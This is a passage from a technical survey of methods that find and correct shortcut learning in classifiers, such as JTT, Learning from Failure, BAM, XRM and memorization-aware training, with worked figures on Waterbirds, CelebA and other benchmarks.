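A small network can also learn too much of the real task. The benefit was smaller for easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network could tell them apart without the shortcut. In a separate test on coloured digits, a one-layer classifier relied less on colour than the larger ResNet-56, scoring 61.7% against 38.4% on digits without the colour shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable network size.

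### When the penalty is too strong

If the penalty is too strong, the model can't learn even the shortcut. When the classes differ in size, it may then predict the most common class for every example.

For example, suppose a logistic classifier is trained on data with the Waterbirds group sizes and sees only the background, coded as $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. It also has an unpenalized constant term. When $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.1, the background's weight is too small to outweigh the constant term, which favours landbirds, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird. Its error set then contains all 1,113 waterbirds, only 56 of which conflict with the shortcut, and none of the 184 landbirds on water, which also conflict with it.

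JTT's real error set on Waterbirds was a milder case, since about half of it was waterbirds on water. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) draws training examples equally from all classes to prevent this kind of collapse under large penalties.

### The final model needs the opposite result

A penalty helps the identification model by leaving the minority misclassified. The final model has to classify the minority correctly, including new examples, so its penalty must block memorization without blocking the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments show that the same penalty can do both jobs if the training objective changes. Worst-group test accuracy was:

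| Training | Waterbirds, default penalty | Waterbirds, strong penalty | CelebA, default penalty | CelebA, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 41.1% | 86.7% |

Under the strong penalty, neither method could fit every training example. Standard training kept average accuracy high but lost accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO kept the worst group's training accuracy at 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Some memorization probably remained on Waterbirds, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest.

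Methods that give examples extra weight also need regularization in the final model because the effect of the weights can otherwise fade during training. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and a replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports the same pattern.

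An $\ell_2$ penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the penalty keeping the network's weights from growing without limit, which dropout doesn't do. This fits the earlier argument that extra weight on an example loses its effect as margins grow.

Extra weight also increases the benefit of memorizing an example. Repeating each of JTT's 257 or so Waterbirds errors 100 times raises each image's share of the training data from 1/4,795 to about 1/302. This share replaces $1/n$ in the cost formula, so the penalty has to be about 16 times as strong to discourage memorizing the image as much as before. The final model may therefore need a stronger penalty than the identification model. Liu and colleagues used the same penalty for both, so they had to choose a compromise between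 the two when tuning it.

### Choosing the strength

Like JTT, most of these methods use group labels to choose the penalty. Stromberg and colleagues tuned RAD on held-out data with known groups. *Correct-N-Contrast* tunes the identification model directly by selecting the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy, but this still requires group labels.

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, chooses the regularization strength without group labels. It trains a ResNet-50 with each of five penalties (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0) and saves each model at its highest training accuracy. Within each class, it measures the variance of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It then chooses the penalty with the highest average variance across classes.

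This variance is close to zero when the model has memorized everything, because all the probabilities are near 1. It is also close to zero when the penalty is so strong that every example in a class gets the same prediction. Between these extremes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 1 on the majority and 0 on a minority with share $q$ has a variance of $q(1-q)$. For the waterbirds, $q$ is 5% and the variance is about 0.048. A model that confidently misclassifies half the class would have a variance of 0.25, so the rule can select a model that fails on far more than the minority.

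The rule worked well on NICO++, a set of photographs that Yenamandra and colleagues arranged so that each of six categories usually appeared in its own setting, such as mammals on rocks. When 95% of the images in each setting showed the usual category, accuracy was 23 points higher on training images that followed the shortcut than on those that conflicted with it, compared with a gap of 0.1 points under standard training.

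Yenamandra and colleagues also ranked the training images by how little probability the model gave to the correct label. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 when all conflicting images come first. The penalized model scored 0.31, compared with 0.14 for standard training, 0.25 for training only the last layer, and 0.13 for generalized cross-entropy, the loss function meant to increase reliance on the shortcut. Using group labels to choose the best point in training would have raised the penalized model's score to 0.36. The penalized model still ranked many shortcut-following images above conflicting ones.

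## Can an identification model be trained to ignore shortcut-conflicting examples?

Early stopping and strong penalties limit everything a network learns late in training, including difficult examples that follow the shortcut. Bias amplification methods more directly target the examples that conflict with it. They change the loss, the example weights or the training data so that the identification model is under little pressure to fit conflicting examples and relies more on the shortcut.

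*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this could help by using true group labels to remove 80% of the conflicting images from the biased model's training data. The final model's training data was unchanged. Its accuracy on test data without the shortcut rose from 58.5% to 81.6% on Colored MNIST, from 62.1% to 79.4% on BFFHQ (faces labeled young or old, with gender as the shortcut), and from 53.1% to 79.2% on Dogs & Cats (with colour as the shortcut).

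Without group labels, a method has to guess which examples to ignore. Most guess from the model's own early predictions.

### A loss that favours easy examples

*Learning from Failure* trains its biased network with generalized cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

This loss approaches the standard loss, $-\log p$, as $q$ approaches zero. Its gradient is the standard gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.99$ keeps over 99% of its gradient, while one with $p = 0.01$ keeps only 4%.

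The table below applies this to the Waterbirds group sizes and shows how much of the total gradient on the network's outputs comes from the 240 conflicting images. It assumes that the network gives the same high probability to whichever label the background suggests.

| Probability given to the background's label | Standard loss | Generalized cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 9% |
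| 99% | 84% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 29% |
| 99.99% | over 99% | 46% |

The new loss greatly shrinks the exceptions' gradients, but their share of the total gradient grows as the network becomes more confident. Each exception's gradient also still pushes the network toward the correct label. Suppose that the network can fit one exception only through a detail unique to that example, and that the shortcut's weight stays fixed. Under gradient descent, raising $p$ from 1% to 50% then takes about seven times as long as with the standard loss. By that point the multiplier has risen from 0.04 to 0.62, so the remaining memorization is much faster.

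The loss also delayed memorization in its original use, which was training on data with wrong labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes a model trained with it as fitting the easier, clean data first and memorizing the wrong labels slowly.

*Learning from Failure* trains the biased and final networks side by side. Each example's weight in the final network's loss is

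$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the standard losses of the biased and final networks. If the final network's loss is 0.5, an exception with a biased loss of 4.6 gets a weight of 0.90. Once the biased network has memorized that exception and its loss is 0.01, the weight drops to 0.02, the same as for an ordinary majority example.

The 2020 experiments show that the choice of loss matters a great deal. In the results below, 99% of the training images followed the shortcut. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains photographs of objects, and the shortcut is the type of distortion applied to the image. The figures are accuracy on balanced test data:

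| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.3% | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Two networks, standard loss for the biased one | 49.9% | 25.2% | 22.9% |
| Two networks, generalized cross-entropy for the biased one | 74.0% | 41.4% | 41.3% |

Part of this gain disappears with longer training. In *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of *Learning from Failure* on a version of Colored MNIST fell from 86.7% at its best point in training to 75.1% at the end. On a version of CelebA, it fell by 23.4 points. Reweighting with true group labels also lost 8.7 and 7.8 points on the same datasets, so memorization in the final network probably explains some of the decline. The biased network's memorization is a likely cause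 of the rest, since Hu and colleagues found that such networks still overfit the exceptions.

### Weights that shrink after each mistake

Echoes, the method of Hu and colleagues, lowers the weight of every example that the biased model gets wrong. After each pass through the data, the weight changes as follows:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\ \alpha w & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

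The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. The final model trains at the same time, with weight $1/w$ on each example, rescaled so that every class has the same total. This illustration follows three images through five passes:

| Image | After pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Final model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear landbird on land, always correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
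| Blurred landbird on land, wrong twice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Waterbird on land, always wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 32 |

If all 240 conflicting Waterbirds images were weighted like the one in the last row, their share of the total weight would fall from 5% to under 0.2%.

Fixed weights lose their effect during long training, as earlier sections showed. Echoes avoids this because its weights keep shrinking. An image that stays misclassified has weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so the model never trains on it for more than the equivalent of two full passes. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the total would be ten passes, which gives the model more opportunity to memorize the image. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that values of $\alpha$ near 1 behave like standard training. Values near 0 also worked badly, because the model ignored too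 many examples.

Reducing weights this aggressively assumes the model can learn the shortcut from part of the data. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption by training on random subsets. With a fifth of the images, test accuracy on shortcut-following images fell only from 98.4% to 94.4% on CelebA and from 92.4% to 85.2% on UrbanCars.

The biased model's error rate on conflicting training images stayed high throughout training. Its accuracy on new conflicting images was 65.5% on CelebA and 45.3% on UrbanCars, only three to four points lower than after standard training. Echoes therefore mostly prevents memorization. It does less to stop the model from learning the core feature, and a conflicting image that the model recognizes by that feature keeps its full weight.

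Final worst-group accuracy was 58.7% on the CelebA smiling task and 48.5% on UrbanCars, about 20 and 15 points higher than JTT's. *Learning from Failure* reached 35.5% and 35.7%. However, Hu and colleagues evaluated every method after its last pass, which disadvantages methods that rely on early stopping. Even group DRO, which uses group labels, reached only 37.9% on the smiling task.

The gain came with a 6.5-point drop in average accuracy across the CelebA groups, possibly because of the size of the weights. Applying the rule for the full 100 passes without a limit would give an image that is always misclassified about $10^{30}$ times the weight of one that is always classified correctly.

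Fazla and Hashemi achieve a similar effect by favouring examples with low loss. After each pass, they set the weight of example $i$ to

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\mathrm{median}_j\,\ell_j}\right).$$

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37. Early on, when the median might be 0.5, an exception with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 0.14. Once the median has fallen to 0.05, the same loss gets a weight of about 0.000000002. These weights depend only on the current loss, so an example can regain weight if what the network learns from other images also lowers the loss on that example.

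A second network is then trained with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its outputs before the loss is computed. If the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 1% for a waterbird on land, the second network's output for "waterbird" has to be about 4.6 higher than its output for "landbird" just to bring the combined prediction to 50%. This pushes the second network to rely on the bird itself.

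Each image gets two scores, one from each network, equal to its average loss over that network's training. Averaging helps when memorization comes late. An exception with a loss of 4 for the first 20 of 100 passes and zero afterwards still has an average loss of 0.8.

Fazla and Hashemi cluster the biased network's losses to separate likely exceptions from the rest. They build a small training set from these exceptions and use the second score to choose the remaining images. Standard training with balanced classes on 10% of the Waterbirds images reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy. Training on a random 10% reached 62.2%, and training on a random 10% balanced with true group labels reached 92.7%.

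This result may come partly from discarding majority images, not only from better identification. Ten percent of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so if the clustering found exactly the 240 exceptions, half of the new training set would conflict with the shortcut. According to the minimum-norm argument, discarding majority images should help a network that trains to completion, while giving minority images extra weight should not. The main experiments don't include precision or recall for the clusters, so they can't separate the two effects.

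### A separate place to memorize

Bias amplification (BAM) gives each training example its own trainable offset. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\; y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output before conversion to probabilities. The offset $b_i$ has one number per class, starts at zero and trains together with the network. Li and colleagues remove all the offsets before collecting the error set, so anything stored in them disappears.

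The offset $b_i$ can fit only example $i$. A majority image benefits little from its offset, because thousands of similar images are already training the network to use the background. Few similar images train the network to label an exception correctly, so its offset can supply the correct label before the network has memorized the image's details. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\lambda b_i$ by $-\eta\lambda^2 g$. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 50 therefore makes $\lambda b_i$ change 100 times faster.

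The learned offsets followed this pattern on Waterbirds. They were generally close to zero for majority images and larger for minority images, where they pointed toward the correct class. Li and colleagues also cite a proof from earlier work on wrong labels that training with such offsets is equivalent to an $\ell_2$ penalty in a simplified model of wide networks, which relates BAM to the strong regularization in the previous section.

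The main benefit is that the stopping time matters much less. Li and colleagues varied both $\lambda$ and the number of passes in the first stage on Waterbirds, and measured final worst-group accuracy:

| $\lambda$ | 80 passes | 100 passes | 120 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no offsets) | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

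At the best settings for each $\lambda$, the difference was smaller (87.1% without offsets versus 90.2% at $\lambda = 35$). Accuracy was still 88.6% at $\lambda = 100$, although an offset that is too strong could fit every label by itself and leave the network with nothing to learn.

For the final model, BAM continues training the same network with extra weight on the error set. This worked better than starting a new network at every first-stage length that Li and colleagues tried. BAM's worst-group accuracy was higher than that of their own JTT runs on all four standard datasets:

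| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| BAM | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, selected without group labels | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |

The last row is for the model whose accuracy differs least between classes. Selecting this model requires only class labels, but Li and colleagues took several other settings from JTT, which had been tuned with group labels.

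### Filtering with several models

A model that never trains on an exception can't memorize it. BiasEnsemble, the method of Lee and colleagues, tries to remove the exceptions before the main training begins:

1. Train five networks from different random starts with generalized cross-entropy, for 1,000 updates each. The main training lasts 50,000.
2. Mark an image as shortcut-following if at least three of the five give its correct label a probability of 99% or more.
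3. Train the biased model on the marked images only, with the standard loss.
4. Run the biased model on all the training images to compute weights for the final model.

Using several networks helps because a shortcut can consist of many visual cues. Lee and colleagues found that one network recognized gender mainly from the lips and another from the hairstyle, so each missed shortcut-following images that the other would have identified.

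They report what share of each kind of image remained after filtering, when 1% of the training data conflicted with the shortcut. These shares imply the following recall and precision for the discarded images:

| Dataset | Recall, one network | Recall, five networks | Precision, one network | Precision, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 99% | 6% | 96% |
| BFFHQ | 76% | 76% | 5% | 9% |
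| Dogs & Cats | 88% | 91% | 6% | 7% |
| BAR | 40% | 49% | 13% | 23% |

BAR is a dataset of action photographs in which the location is the shortcut. The filter is nearly perfect on Colored MNIST but imprecise on photographs. Low precision does less harm in this filter than in JTT's error set, because a discarded image gets extra weight only if the biased model later has a high loss on it.

Discarding too many majority images can still hurt accuracy. Lee and colleagues used true labels to cut the conflicting images to 20%. When they also cut the majority images to 20%, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 81.6% to 63.2%. They conclude that the biased model needs enough majority images to learn the shortcut. The ratio between the two kinds of image may matter even more. On all three datasets, keeping 20% of both gave better results than keeping all the data, although the ratio was the same,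 so a smaller training set was not harmful by itself.

Adding BiasEnsemble to *Learning from Failure* raised accuracy from 69.2% to 75.1% on BFFHQ and from 71.7% to 81.5% on Dogs & Cats. Filtering with one network gave 71.5% and 77.0%. These figures are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they don't show whether accuracy fell later.

Effective bias-conflicting scoring (ECS), the method of Zhao and colleagues, filters continuously while two networks train together. It compares the probability that each gives to the correct label with a threshold $\eta$:

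- If both probabilities are above $\eta$, both networks train on the image.
- If neither is, both ignore it.
- If only one is, that network takes a step that increases its loss on the image, because it may have memorized it. The other network ignores it.

An image's score is one minus the average of the two probabilities, averaged over all passes. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately and report average precision, in which a random ranking would score about 2% on this Colored MNIST and 1% on this CelebA:

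| How the images are scored | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| JTT's early stopping | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Standard training, averaged over passes | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, averaged over passes | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One network that trains only on confident images, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
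| Full ECS | 98.8% | 67.6% |

This comparison of identification methods is the most informative because it uses the same datasets and measure throughout. Averaging accounts for much of the improvement and requires no change to training. It raises the score of generalized cross-entropy from 37.0% to 89.3% on Colored MNIST, as expected if the network separates the groups well early in training and memorizes the exceptions later. The second network adds less, with gains of 3.8 and 6.1 points.

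ECS depends on a suitable threshold $\eta$. If $\eta$ is too low, the networks train on exceptions and recall falls, and if it is too high, they ignore difficult majority images and precision falls. Zhao and colleagues used 0.9 for two-class tasks and 0.5 or 0.1 for ten-class tasks.

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) describes a biased committee that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its members differ because they train on different random resamples of the data. The more members misclassify an example, the more weight it gets in training the final model. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) combines a similar group of classifiers with generalized cross-entropy.

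Resampling protects against memorization even if each committee member memorizes all of its own data. A standard bootstrap sample draws $n$ examples with replacement, so any given example has about a 37% chance of being left out. More than a third of the members would be trained without a particular waterbird on land, and they would probably misclassify it if they relied on the background.

### Training on synthetic images

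Ciranni and colleagues train the biased classifier only on synthetic images. They first use the full dataset and its class labels to train a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. When at least 95% of a class follows the shortcut, they expect the model to generate mostly shortcut-following images. They then train the classifier on 1,000 synthetic images per class and use it to classify the real training images. Its mistakes determine the groups for group DRO, or its losses replace those of the biased network in *Learning from Failure*.

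The classifier can't memorize the details of a real waterbird on land because it has never trained on one. It could still memorize such details indirectly if the diffusion model reproduced real exceptions. Two people checked the generated images for the shortcut, and automatic captions of the synthetic Waterbirds images often mentioned land and water.

Ciranni and colleagues report that the classifier's mistakes separate images that follow the shortcut from images that conflict with it with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. They call this very high, but labelling every image as shortcut-following would score about 95% and 99.5%. If the figures are simple shares of all training images, about 530 Waterbirds images are in the wrong category. Conflicting images would then make up at most 31% of the classifier's errors, even if it misclassified all 240 of them. The same calculation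 gives at most 11% for BFFHQ. JTT's Waterbirds error set would have an accuracy of about 94.5%, although it contained only half of the conflicting images.

The final models still performed well. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.3% using all the mistakes and 90.8% using only those with unusually high loss. The stricter selection helped more on BFFHQ, where only 0.5% of the images conflict with the shortcut. It raised accuracy on conflicting test images from 71.4% to 74.7%.

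The method requires a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ's 19,200 images took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may suffer when the training set is very small.

### Final accuracy on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the only benchmark that most of these methods share. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the figure for *Learning from Failure* as Ciranni and colleagues list it:

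| Method | What keeps exceptions out of the first model | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure* | Generalized cross-entropy | 78.0% |
| JTT | Early stopping and regularization | 86.7% |
| BAM | Offsets for each example | 89.2% |
| Diffusing DeBias, with group DRO | Synthetic training images | 90.8% |
| Diffusing DeBias, with loss-based weights | Synthetic training images | 91.6% |
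| Fazla and Hashemi's method | Weights that favour low loss | 91.9% |

The methods also differ in how they train the final model, so the ranking doesn't isolate the quality of identification. Comparing the first and fifth rows comes closest to isolating it, because both use the same formula for the final model's weights. The 13.6-point difference suggests that a better biased model helps considerably, although the two results come from separate experiments.

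### Why early mistakes persist

Most of these methods reduce training on an example because the model currently gets it wrong. The model then has less opportunity to correct the error, which tends to reinforce any wrong guess about the example. Under generalized cross-entropy, a difficult majority image with $p = 0.05$ keeps only 12% of its gradient. Echoes never restores a weight it has reduced, and BiasEnsemble never returns a discarded image to the biased model's training data.

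Reducing the weights of misclassified examples is especially risky for rare classes. If a network starts by classifying every bird as a landbird, reducing the weights of the misclassified waterbirds would make it even harder for the network to learn that water predicts waterbirds. Echoes therefore reduces weights only in classes with an error rate below a threshold, which was 30% on UrbanCars and 50% on the other datasets.

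Conflicting images can also be kept by mistake. If the model happens to classify one correctly at first, the image stays in the training data, where the model can memorize it. Using several networks doesn't necessarily prevent this, because voting only removes mistakes that the networks don't share. On BFFHQ, using five networks instead of one reduced the share of majority images that BiasEnsemble wrongly discarded from 15.5% to 7.8%, but the share of conflicting images that it kept stayed at 24%.

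ECS and the method of Fazla and Hashemi let an ignored image return if training on other images raises its probability enough. This is more likely for majority images that resemble many others than for unusual ones. In Diffusing DeBias, the classifier's mistakes don't affect which images it trains on. But if the diffusion model rarely generates an unusual kind of majority image, the classifier may misclassify the real ones however long it trains.

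## Which signals still reveal minority examples after they have been memorized?

Memorizing a training example removes the network's error on it, but does not remove the error the network would make if it had trained without that example. A method that measures this held-out error can find minority examples however long the network trains.

Other methods look for different signs of memorization, such as how an example's loss changed during training or how easily the trained network changes its prediction.

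### Twin networks and held-out predictions

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, obtains a held-out prediction for every training example from a single round of training:

1. Assign each example at random to one of two networks, so that each network trains on about half of the data.
2. At every training step, run both networks on all examples. An example's held-out prediction comes from the network that doesn't train on it.
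3. Update each network on its own half, giving every class the same total weight.
4. Replace some of the labels with the class that the held-out prediction favours. The chance of a replacement grows with the confidence of the prediction.
5. After training, mark an example as a mistake if either network disagrees with its original label. Each combination of class and mark is an inferred group.

For a held-out prediction with probability $p$ for its favoured class, and $K$ classes in total, the chance of a replacement in step 4 is

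$$\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

With two classes and confidence $p$, this equals $2p-1$, which is 0 at 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0.9 at 95%. Few labels change at the start, when the networks' predictions are close to chance. Replacing a label has no effect if the example already has the favoured label, and a label can change back if the held-out prediction changes.

Without step 4, the method would miss most of the minority. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a standard model correctly classifies about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group on new images. At that rate, two ordinary networks would misclassify only about 21 of the 56 waterbirds on land when these were held out, leaving the other 35 in the same inferred group as the waterbirds on water. JTT's well-timed error set contained 49 of the 56.

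Changing the labels makes the networks rely more on the shortcut. Once a waterbird on land is labeled "landbird", it looks like any other landbird on land, so the network that trains on it has no exception to memorize. Both networks then classify the image as a landbird, which is wrong by its original label. On Waterbirds, nearly all of the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups, the number of changes levelled off during training, and the two networks mostly agreed. None of the landbirds on land were marked as mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried removing either the held-out data or the label changes, and found that XRM needs both.

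A test on composite images shows how strongly XRM networks come to depend on the shortcut. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which matched the label in 99% of the training data. The bottom half showed a coat or a dress, which always matched the label. When the researchers removed the digit, a standard model's outputs still varied somewhat with the clothing, but an XRM network's outputs hardly varied. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with the inferred groups and 85.3% with the true ones, compared with 50.7% for standard training.

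### Choosing settings by counting changed labels

XRM's learning rate, weight penalty and batch size can be chosen without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten random combinations and kept the one whose final labels differed most often from the originals. The reasoning is that each changed label marks an example that a network confidently misclassified without having trained on it.

The count is only meaningful while the networks still classify the majority correctly, because a network that was wrong about everything would also change many labels. The researchers therefore discarded combinations that misclassified a whole class. On Waterbirds, the count closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy. The combination with the most changes led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and combinations with quite different settings did almost as well.

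Every validation example is new to both networks, so the same rule can infer groups for the validation set. The final model can then be selected by its worst accuracy on these groups. Worst-group test accuracy with group DRO was:

| Groups given to group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| XRM's groups | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
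| True groups | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

XRM's groups work about as well as the true ones here, but this depends on how the final model is trained. When training instead gave each group equal weight, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with the true ones. With subsampling, it was 77.7% and 87.1%. On CivilComments, subsampling reached 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with the true ones.

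For the image benchmarks, XRM trained only a linear layer in each twin network, on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. These results therefore don't show how well XRM works when a large image network can adapt all its weights to memorize exceptions.

### When the easy feature is the right one

XRM assumes that whatever the networks learn fastest is a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when this is false, using coloured digits whose shape and colour each predict a noisy label. In some versions the relationship between shape and label stays the same in the test data while colour becomes misleading, and in others the reverse is true. The table gives average test accuracy, with the last column showing what a model would score if it used only the reliable feature:

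| How often each feature matches the label in training | Reliable feature | Standard training | XRM with group DRO | Reliable feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

In the second and fourth rows, the networks learn colour first, XRM marks the digits whose colour conflicts with the label, and group DRO pushes the final model away from the feature it should have used. The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, as do the last two. No method could determine from the training data alone which feature to trust, so using any signal in this section requires someone to judge that the easy feature is the wrong one.

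### Learning which examples to hold out

XRM splits the data at random, while Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, search for the split that makes held-out predictions as inaccurate as possible. One network, the Splitter, assigns each example to a training part or a testing part, and another, the Predictor, trains on the first and classifies the second. The Splitter then learns to move correctly classified examples out of the testing part, and a new Predictor trains from scratch on the revised split.

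Two constraints rule out trivial solutions, such as putting all the waterbirds in the testing part. If $z=1$ means that an example is in the training part, the Splitter minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gap}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.75)\big) + \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid z)\,\|\,P(y)\big).$$

The first term is low when the Splitter sends examples that the Predictor classifies correctly to the training part and the rest to the testing part. The second keeps about three quarters of the data in the training part, and the third keeps the mix of classes similar in both parts. ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

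The Splitter assigns each example to the training or testing part based on its content and label, so similar examples tend to end up together. If the Predictor fails on a few waterbirds with forest backgrounds in the testing part, the Splitter can also move similar waterbirds there from the training part. Background and bird type are then more strongly correlated in the data used to train the next Predictor, so it makes more mistakes on the exceptions. On MultiNLI, a Predictor scored 79.4% on the testing part of a random split and 27.8% on the testing part of the learned split. In the training part of the learned split, most sentences with negation words were contradictions.

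With groups from the learned split, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI, without any group labels. The Waterbirds result was somewhat easier to reach because Bao and Barzilay combined the training and validation sets. Backgrounds are balanced in the validation set, so about 14% of the combined 5,994 images conflicted with the shortcut, instead of 5% in the training set alone.

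The assumed 75/25 split also suits small minorities poorly. A quarter of the combined Waterbirds data is about 1,500 images, but only about 840 conflict with the shortcut. Even a perfect Splitter that met the constraint exactly would have to fill 44% of the testing part with majority images.

The larger drawback is the amount of computation. Bao and Barzilay report that the procedure usually converges within 50 rounds, and each round requires training a new Predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues measured about 20 hours for one run on Waterbirds, compared with 10 minutes for XRM on the same GPU. When they varied the assumed split and the Predictor's early-stopping rule, worst-group accuracy changed by up to 7 points in either direction.

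### Using held-out predictions without forming groups

Memorization-aware training, introduced by Bayat and colleagues, feeds the held-out predictions directly into the final model's loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i)+\log p^{\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i),\; y_i\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's output before conversion to probabilities, and $p^{\mathrm{ho}}$ is a calibrated version of the predictions from a trained pair of XRM networks. Calibration replaces each prediction with the actual proportion of each label among examples that received the same prediction. The shift applies only during training.

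The Waterbirds group sizes show what the shift does. Suppose the held-out predictions simply follow the background. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 56 show waterbirds, so the calibrated probability of "waterbird" for any of these images is 1.6%. The last column below is the advantage that the shift gives to the correct label over the other one:

| Group | Calibrated probability of correct label | Advantage from the shift |
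|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | +4.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 85.2% | +1.7 |
| Landbird on water | 14.8% | −1.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6% | −4.1 |

The shift already contains all the information the background gives about the label, so the network gains nothing by learning the background again, but it can lower the loss by learning about the bird. Fazla and Hashemi use the same method in their second network, but their biased network trains on every example, so it needs a special weighting to avoid memorizing the exceptions.

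Bayat and colleagues also argue that the effect of a shift lasts longer than that of extra weight. In the earlier experiment with 100 points, a shift changed the final classifier, while reweighting did not, but that shift grew in proportion to the size of the classifier's weights. The shift in the method's own loss is fixed once the XRM networks have trained, so by the earlier argument about margins, its effect should fade in the same way as that of extra weight. The main experiments don't test this, because Bayat and colleagues ended training when worst-group validation accuracy stopped improving.

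Memorization-aware training, using XRM's inferred groups for this validation step, reached a worst-group test accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.9% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 68.1% on CivilComments. XRM with group DRO scored the same on Waterbirds, about a point lower on CelebA and MultiNLI, and 4.1 points higher on CivilComments. With true validation groups, the accuracy of memorization-aware training rose to 74.0% on CivilComments and changed by less than two points elsewhere. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions rather than from how the final model uses them.

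Memorization-aware training may be more useful when there are several shortcuts, because it never has to sort examples into groups. In a simulation with two shortcut features, standard training did no better than chance on new examples from the smallest group, while memorization-aware training was almost perfect on every group. The two shortcuts always pointed the same way, apart from random noise, so they were easier to handle than the separate shortcuts in UrbanCars.

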